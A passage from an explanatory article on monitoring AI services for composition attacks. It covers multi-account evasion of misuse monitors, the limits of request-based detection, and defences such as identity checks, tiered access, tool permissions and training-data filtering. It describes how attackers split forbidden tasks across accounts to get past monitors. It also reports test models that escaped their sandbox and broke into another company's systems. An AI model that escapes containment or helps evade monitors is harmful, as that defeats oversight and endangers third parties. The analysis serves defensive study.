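After 500 conversations it is 98 per cent. Isak and Dressman tested what happens when an attacker's history also contains harmless conversations. That test doesn't measure how often Magnet would flag a harmless customer after years of use. A provider could let old entries expire, but then it would miss a patient attacker.

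The ledger also records only kinds of capability. It could show that the employee has obtained two pay totals, but not that the groups differ by one person, which makes the totals dangerous together. It covers an attack only if an expert has already divided it into parts and the attacker uses a single account.

### Clusters of requests across accounts

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor for attackers who use several accounts. It can't compare every new request with everything that all customers have sent, so it sorts requests into groups as they arrive:

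1. An ordinary monitor scores the current conversation for suspiciousness between 0 and 1.
2. A second model turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the conversation is suspicious in itself, or if its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads it alongside the most relevant earlier conversations and decides whether to refuse the request.

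If a service groups a million past conversations into 5,000 clusters, the third step takes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The computationally intensive fourth step rarely runs, and Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99 per cent of traffic.

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 computer security exercises in which a weaker model divided the work among stronger agents that each knew only their own subtask. On a selection of difficult exercises, the weaker model solved none by itself and 37 to 40 per cent with the agents' help. The researchers mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. Their monitor caught the attacks about 30 per cent earlier than a monitor that read one conversation at a time, and had a better trade-off between finding attacks and raising false alarms.

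The advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. All the attacks also came from the same system, which may have given their subtasks a common style that made them easier to cluster. But Brown and colleagues had a team with full access to the monitor's design try to defeat it for two months, and Brown and colleagues improved the monitor in response.

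Grouping requests by similarity can also miss composition attacks, because the parts may not resemble one another. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding may place these requests far apart and put two unrelated questions about batteries close together. Their proposed defence therefore retrieves earlier requests that may belong with the current one, using the small model (22 million parameters) that they trained to match requests to aims. A guard model then judges the whole set.

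### When an alarm is in time

These systems were tested on different data and count success differently, so their detection rates aren't comparable. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 monitor configurations on the same set of about 6,200 transcripts and also measured when each monitor raised its first alarm.

They count an alarm as timely if it falls within a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the overall goal. Suppose an agent agrees in message 8 to copy the payroll into an employee's private folder, and in message 16 emails everybody's salary to all the staff. A first alarm anywhere from message 8 to message 16 is timely. One at message 3 is early, and one at message 20 is late because the agent can't recall the email.

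The next table shows results for split-up tasks, with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. For each monitor, Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations. The figures are percentages of harmful conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Flagged at any time | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4 | 33.4 |
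| The whole conversation, for the intent of the tasks | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 93.2 | 49.5 |
| The requests and tool results so far, with a prompt by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | 94.9 | 26.1 |

Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early. The shares of timely alarms are somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure those shares. When they chose the thresholds on separate data, the shares fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The monitor that quotes suspicious passages had the best timing, but it has to run twice for each message from the agent, once to select the passages and once to score them.

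An early alarm during a real attack still stops the attack, so it is much less serious than a late one. Raising alarms early mainly harms innocent users whose conversations begin the same way, and the limit on false alarms already accounts for some of that harm. Early alarms are also harder to check, because a reviewer who gets one at message 3 may find nothing wrong and dismiss it.

The first row of the table shows that a monitor that saw only the agent's current message still flagged 78 per cent of the harmful conversations. Many of these agents must therefore have done something that looked harmful in itself. This makes the benchmark easier than a pure composition attack, in which no single message would look harmful.

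A single model, Gemma 4, also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions. Another language model marked the message where each harm window opened. When a different model repeated the marking for 40 conversations, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5 per cent of them.

### Ten attackers among a million accounts

The false-alarm limit of 10 per cent would be far too high for a large service, because attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to attackers, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

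10 × 0.90 = 9 true flags
999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false flags

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. To make half of the flags correct, the provider would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 111,000.

The same monitor looks much better in a test with a higher share of attackers:

| Harmless accounts for each attacker | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 per cent |
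| 10 | 90 per cent |
| 100 | 47 per cent |
| 99,999 | 0.09 per cent |

About 95 per cent of Magnet's flags were correct in its test. At the same detection rate and the estimated 3.6 per cent false-alarm rate, it would find seven or eight attackers in this population and flag about 36,000 innocent customers.

It also matters what the provider counts. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per *conversation* is much worse than 1 per cent per account. If an innocent customer has 50 conversations and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

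1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

A second stage of review can remove most of the false flags. Suppose a better monitor examines the 10,009 flagged accounts and confirms 90 per cent of the real attackers and 1 per cent of the innocent customers. About 8 attackers and 100 innocent customers remain, so roughly one flag in 13 is correct. At ten minutes per case, people could review these 108 cases in 18 hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for all the original flags.

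Adding the second monitor means missing one more attacker. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are independent, which they often won't be. A manager who needs the same two totals as the attacker will look suspicious to both monitors if both read the same records. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the innocent customers, 2,000 of them would still be flagged. A second monitor therefore helps most when it uses new information, such as whether the person who asked for the totals manages that team.

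Reviewing flags in stages also lets a provider make the first stage more sensitive, because a flag there only sends the exchange to the next stage. At the rates in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe would send about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. Brown and colleagues' monitor also reviews in stages, using a language model only for suspicious clusters.

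The number of false flags a provider can accept depends on how it responds to a flag. Withholding one pay total from 100 innocent people is a nuisance, but they can ask the payroll department instead. Closing their accounts or reporting them to the police would be much harder to justify when only one flag in 13 is correct.

### Keeping the histories

To look for those 10 attackers, the provider has to keep records on all 1,000,000 accounts. People ask language models about their health, their debts and their marriages. Records of these conversations can leak, and courts and governments can demand them. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Most of the models they tried as monitors of the agent's actions flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent had refused to take what would have been its first harmful action.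 The refusal had already prevented the harm, but the flag could still expose the user's conversation to a human reviewer.

Providers argue that some misuse is visible only in such records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns by other AI labs to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic says it traced them through IP addresses, data about the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. One campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges, and its accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. This argument best supports keeping data about accounts and timing, which a provider can store without the text of every conversation.

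The company also reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it disrupted operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026 and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considered this appropriate. This sharing may help stop attackers who move between services, but it also means information about a user can leave the service. Both reports are Anthropic's own accounts, and readers can't tell from a list of successful investigations how many innocent people's conversations the company examined.

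The monitors differ in how much data they need to store. TurnGate uses only the current conversation, which the model needs anyway. Magnet could in principle store only the ledger, which would take 200 bits per account for 200 capabilities. But a reviewer would then have no text to check whether a flag was correct, and the ledger itself could reveal a good deal about a person. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores the suspicious conversations in each cluster because its second stage must read them.

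A provider can often keep much less if the assistant has a narrow purpose. For each total it gives out, the payroll assistant could store the date, the account and the list of people included, but not the amount or the rest of the conversation. That would be enough to detect when a new total differs from an earlier one by a single person. The provider of a general-purpose assistant can't shorten the record this way, because it doesn't know in advance which details will matter.

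## When the provider cannot see who combines the answers

A provider that kept every request and answer would still have no record of what users did with the answers. To study how much this gap matters, Sun and colleagues prove limits on what a monitor could achieve even with unlimited computing power, the complete history of the service and exact information about what each request could contribute to a forbidden task.

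### Two worlds with the same record

Someone can assemble the forbidden pay ranking from three functions, one to read a table, one to sort it and one to print names. Suppose three accounts each ask the assistant for one of these functions. If they belong to three programmers who have never met, and each uses the function in her own work, nobody can rank the staff. But an employee who receives all three answers has the whole program, even if the requests were worded and timed identically.

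The provider's record is identical in both worlds, so a monitor, which bases its decisions on that record, makes the same decisions in both (assuming any random numbers it uses are also the same). If it passes all three requests, the employee gets his ranking. If it blocks one, it refuses a programmer in the other world who has done nothing wrong. A monitor that blocked everything would prevent the ranking but still couldn't distinguish the two worlds.

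Understanding each request better doesn't help the provider distinguish the two worlds. Sun and colleagues prove that the result also covers anything the provider can calculate from the record, such as summaries, classifier scores, the model's internal states and the proposed answers. All of these are the same in both worlds. Magnet's ledger, for example, would contain the same entries. The provider needs information from outside the record.

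Two explanations can fit the same record without being equally likely. If three new accounts request the three functions within a minute and pay with the same card, pooling is much more likely than coincidence. Anthropic used clues of this kind to trace the campaigns to collect Claude's answers. Sun and colleagues accept that such clues exist, and their two worlds show only that the provider can't use the record to tell pooling from coincidence when an attacker leaves no clues. To calculate how much worse off this leaves the provider, they need a stronger assumption.

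### The price of stopping an attack

The roles are assumed to be interchangeable. For each part, the attacker's request is grouped with its matched controls, the innocent requests for the same capability. Whatever the provider observes, every request in the group is equally likely to be the attacker's.

Suppose the employee who wants to know Ana's salary needs the total for five people and the total for four. In the same week, nine innocent colleagues ask for the total for five and three ask for the total for four. If the monitor blocks his request for the total for four with probability r, it must block each of the three innocent requests with the same probability, so it refuses 3r innocent requests on average. Blocking the total for five instead would raise that average to 9r, and no mixture of the two would bring it below 3r.

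If the company is willing to refuse at most B innocent requests on average, then r is at most B/3, and the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − B/3. When B is 1, the employee succeeds at least two-thirds of the time.

A provider with several forbidden tasks has to pay this price for each of them. For every task, count the controls for the part that the fewest innocent users request, and let D be the sum of these counts. D is then the number of innocent requests that the provider must refuse to stop every task, and

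attack success ≥ max(0, 1 − B/D)

"Attack success" here means the attacker's highest chance of completing any one task. The formula assumes that he tries each part once, that no two tasks share a part, and that he has no other way to get the result. If several tasks needed the same part, a single refusal could disrupt all of them and the provider would do better.

A provider can reach the limit exactly with a crude policy. It makes one random draw for all the tasks and, with probability B/D, refuses everyone who asks for the chosen part of any task. Otherwise it refuses nobody. The tasks must share a draw because separate draws give an attacker who would be satisfied with any one result more chances to succeed. With two tasks and a block probability of one half, he fails a quarter of the time if the draws are separate and half the time if the tasks share one.

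Sun and colleagues worked this out for 91 tasks with 365 parts. In the simplest case, each part has exactly one control, so D is 91, and full protection means refusing

91 / 365 ≈ 24.9 per cent

of the controls. If the provider will refuse no more than 1 per cent, B is 3.65 and attack success is at least

1 − 3.65 / 91 ≈ 96 per cent

The 24.9 per cent follows from the set-up and doesn't measure real demand. When every part has the same number of controls, the share of innocent requests refused under full protection is one divided by the average number of parts in a task, which is about four here. Real demand is probably less even. If only one innocent request in a hundred concerned the least wanted parts, full protection would mean refusing 1 per cent of innocent requests.

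With the 11,393 controls that the researchers generated, D is 1,998, which is the 17.5 per cent given earlier. Capping this share at 1 per cent would still leave attack success at about 94 per cent. The 17.5 per cent figure may also be too high. The study required at least ten controls for every part of a task, which excluded 171 of the 262 working tasks and left 91. The excluded tasks may be the ones that a provider could block with the least loss of legitimate use, although a shortage of controls could also mean that the generating models had trouble writing them.

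A provider that doesn't insist on stopping every task can start with those that lose the fewest controls. Stopping a quarter of the 91 tasks this way would lose 2.2 per cent of the controls, about half of what it would be if the loss rose in proportion to the number of tasks stopped.

### Users the provider already knows

If innocent users keep returning through accounts the provider knows, while the attacker uses new ones, their roles are no longer interchangeable. The provider can then choose one part of each task and refuse the first request for it from any unfamiliar account.

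In Sun and colleagues' most favourable case, all the innocent requests used as controls for a part came from one long-standing account. The rule stopped every attack and refused one innocent request per task, or 91 out of 11,393. When each innocent request came from a new account, the same rule refused 1,998 of them, and the wording of the requests did not contribute to the increase.

| Innocent requests | Refusals needed for full protection | Attack success if refusals may not exceed 1 per cent |
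|---|---|---|
| One per part, users not recognisable | 24.9 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 11,393 in all, users not recognisable | 17.5 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 11,393 in all, users recur and are recognisable | 0.8 per cent | 0 |

Real services lie in between. When Sun and colleagues assigned the innocent requests to accounts at random and refused 1 per cent of them, the median attack success was 80 per cent, and success was between 36 and 91 per cent in nine-tenths of the assignments. Repeated attempts remove the favourable case. The rule also puts the whole burden on new customers, who may have the same needs as existing ones.

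### Understanding requests is not enough

Sun and colleagues also tested practical monitors, which were allowed to refuse at most 1 per cent of the controls and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. On tasks built the same way as those used for tuning, the best monitor within these limits stopped 2.4 per cent of the attacks. Five of eight scoring methods separated requests for a listed part from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, but none reliably distinguished the attacker's requests from the controls.

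All the monitors that used a language model as a judge used the same small model, with 2 billion parameters, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a stronger judge could do. Another test avoided this weakness by using a ledger in which each request was always correctly labeled with the part it supplied. The table compares two ways of keeping this ledger with a hypothetical monitor that was also given the recipient of each answer.

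| What the monitor tracks | Attacks that succeed | Controls refused |
|---|---|---|
| Parts obtained by all users together | 0 | 22.3 per cent |
| Parts obtained by each account | 100 per cent | 0 |
| Parts obtained by each group that shares its answers | 0 | 0 |

With one ledger for all users, the provider treats three unconnected programmers as one attacker, but with a ledger for each account it misses the attack, because every part went to a new account. Only the imaginary monitor can both clear the programmers and catch the attacker, and its only advantage is that it has information about where the answers go.

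The researchers constructed the controls in these tests, and every control began with the same 162-character passage, which the original attack requests lacked. This difference made several scoring methods appear to distinguish attackers from innocent users very well. When the researchers deleted the passage, those methods did about as well as chance.

The researchers also rotated the attacker's role among the requests for each part. This makes the roles interchangeable by design, so the experiment can't show whether real attackers resemble real customers this closely. Public request datasets don't record who shares answers with whom, and the 91 tasks are synthetic programming exercises. The results are good evidence for how the mechanism works, but not for how often it defeats a deployed service.

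The same reasoning gives an idea of how good a clue would have to be. Suppose some extra evidence lets the provider block the attacker's requests ten times as often as the controls. In the case of one control per part, a 1 per cent cap would then leave attack success at

1 − (10 × 3.65) / 91 ≈ 60 per cent

To stop every attack under that cap, the provider would have to block the attacker's requests about 25 times as often as it blocks the controls. For the practical monitors that blocked any controls on the main test tasks, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.12.

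### Verified identity

A composition attack across accounts works because the provider can't connect the attacker's requests for the parts. If every person had to prove their identity and could hold only one account, a lone attacker's requests would all appear in the same history. Each account's ledger, which stopped nothing in the test, could then record all the parts they requested.

Nobody seems to have measured how much identity checks reduce composition attacks. The case for them rests on the calculations above, and it doesn't account for people working together. Employees who use the payroll assistant already log in under their own names, but one of them can still ask a friend to request the second total. With identity checks, an attack that one person could carry out with four accounts needs four people. That makes the attack harder to organise and gives investigators names to start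 from, but it doesn't show the provider that the four are working together.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, requires individual security researchers who want fewer restrictions to pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those that banks use. Since September 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes an approved account harder to steal and probably harder to share.

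Such a rule excludes people without suitable documents and people with good reasons not to give their names, such as journalists' sources. It also ties conversations to legal identities, which makes a leak of the provider's records much worse. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible source of evidence about who is pooling answers. With these, a user could prove that he is a real person with only one account without revealing who he is. The provider would still need a history for each pseudonym, and a long enough history can identify someone by itself.

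### Different permissions for different people

A provider that withholds part of a forbidden answer from everyone harms the innocent people who need that part. Under *tiered access*, the provider withholds it from the general public but supplies it to people it has vetted, so each tier has its own permissible set. This challenges the premise that the parts must be permissible for everyone because some innocent users need them.

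Vetting users could greatly reduce the number of innocent requests refused. If nine-tenths of the 1,998 innocent requests in the earlier calculation came from vetted users, the provider would have to refuse only about 200 of them, or 1.8 per cent of the controls instead of 17.5 per cent.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their strongest models for computer security work in 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to nearly 50 partners through Project Glasswing. It later invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a second programme for vetted security professionals. In October, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a larger version with three tiers of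 access, while the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work".

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for advanced testing of systems whose owners have agreed to it. In November, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers only. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity under its own safety framework, up from "High" for the previous model.

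Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes an internal OpenAI evaluation that provides the best available figures on what the tiers change. The evaluation used requests for advanced security work that attackers also do.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2 per cent |
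| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95 per cent |

An ordinary customer gets much less of this work done than a Red customer. However, the requests openly concerned advanced attack techniques, so the evaluation shows that the safeguards recognise such requests but doesn't test composition. The parts in the study by Sun and colleagues were functions that programmers could plausibly want for innocent reasons. A tier that covered them would also have to cover much everyday programming, and Anthropic says it is already trying to block fewer secure-coding requests by mistake.

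Vetted users can pool answers too. OpenAI prohibits Daybreak members from reselling their access or sharing it with outsiders, and it limits them to systems they own or have permission to test. It can withdraw access from someone who breaks these rules, but it can't observe a member forwarding an answer by email. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

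Restricting a model's release also helps only for a limited time. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without equivalent safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*. An attacker can then ask another provider for what the first one withholds.

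In the meantime, the restrictions fall partly on the people they are meant to help. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, but Red is open only to organisations. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The evaluation gives this complaint some support, since Blue raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. Members also give up some privacy, because OpenAI monitors their use and approval doesn't by default include an agreement to keep none of their data.

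Still, the early partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks, by Anthropic's count. Restricted access let them use the model for this work while it stayed unavailable to the public, a benefit that would have been lost if the model had been withheld from everyone.

### Limits on queries

A limit on the number of requests restricts how many parts one account can collect. It works best against attacks that need many answers, such as spelling out a text one bit at a time. It works poorly against most composition attacks because they need few requests. Working out Ana's salary takes two, and the 91 tasks take about four each, so a limit low enough to stop them would make the assistant useless.

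A limit can still reduce the scale of an attack. Someone who wants to complete 1,000 tasks of four parts each needs 4,000 answers. An account limited to 50 requests a day would need 80 days for this, but 80 accounts could finish in one day. The limit's effect therefore depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. If opening an account takes 30 euros' worth of fees or effort, using a new one for each part of a four-part task takes 120 euros' worth. That might deter a curious colleague but is unlikely to deter a state-sponsored espionage group.

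Sun and colleagues list rate limits and payment among the mechanisms that could change their result, but they did not test any particular limit. They conclude that effective protection needs either independent evidence about who is pooling answers or a way to make new identities and further attempts substantially harder or more expensive. A provider that only counts requests needs little personal information to enforce query limits. These limits are hardest on people with heavy but legitimate workloads, and a fee for each account excludes people who can't pay it.

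### Permissions on tools

The attacker also needs somewhere to combine the parts without interference. When agents do the work, they combine the parts in databases, mail systems and other services, whose owners can decide what each agent may do there.

For example, a company could let one agent read the payroll and another send email, but allow no agent to do both. An employee who split the task "email everybody's salary to all the staff" into harmless steps would then find that the agent that read the salaries could not email them. The company wouldn't have to work out what he intended or which requests belonged together. Records from the tools would also be new evidence in the sense of the two-worlds argument, because they show where the results of different requests end up, which the text of the requests does not.

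Sun and colleagues suggest limiting what an attacker can combine through restricted tools, narrow permissions and *sandboxing* (running an agent in an isolated environment), but their experiments don't test any of these. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows that a capable agent may get around such barriers. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models found weaknesses in their testing environment, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work for the test. They were therefore not typical of a public service, but permissions still protect a system only if the software that enforces them is secure.

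The loss of privacy is fairly small, because a company can check actions in its own systems without reading everyone's conversations. But agents may become considerably less useful, because people use them to move work from one service to another, and each barrier between services means somebody has to approve the transfer or do it by hand.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

If a model has never learned an essential fact, no set of permitted answers can reveal it. Composition attacks depend on the answers together containing what the attacker lacks, and removing knowledge from the model is meant to prevent that. It is also the only measure considered here that still works for open-weight models, where no provider watches the requests.

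O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted to keep out biological knowledge that could contribute to a weapon, and measured that knowledge with harmless stand-in questions from the collection Glukhov and colleagues used. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might be relevant. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4 per cent of the main training collection. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

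When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas much less training can often undo unlearning and similar methods.

When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models could answer well, as the unfiltered ones did. An attacker can therefore get around the filtering by bringing the missing facts from another source and using the model to reason about them. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model probably adds less in such cases. It might still help someone who doesn't understand the passage.

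An additional safeguard called *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models much worse at using such passages. None of the safeguards withstood an attack that combined further training with a supplied passage. In an online service, where users can't alter the model, the ability to use supplied text could even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect the model to a database of the removed knowledge for trusted users only, which would be another form of tiered access.

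Filtering the training data requires no information about users, but it makes the model less useful to people who need the removed knowledge for legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They also tested high-school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of their measure of harmless biology because these subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. The test therefore doesn't measure the effect on the people most likely to notice the difference.

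The method also suits specialised facts, which may appear in a fairly small share of documents, better than general skills, which appear everywhere. A developer could not remove the ability to sort a table and still sell a programming assistant. Ana's salary was never in the training data, because the assistant looks it up. For information like this, the company could get a similar effect by connecting the assistant to a file containing only department totals. Nobody could then work out Ana's salary by asking about four of her colleagues, but her manager would have to get the budget figure for the months of her leave from payroll.
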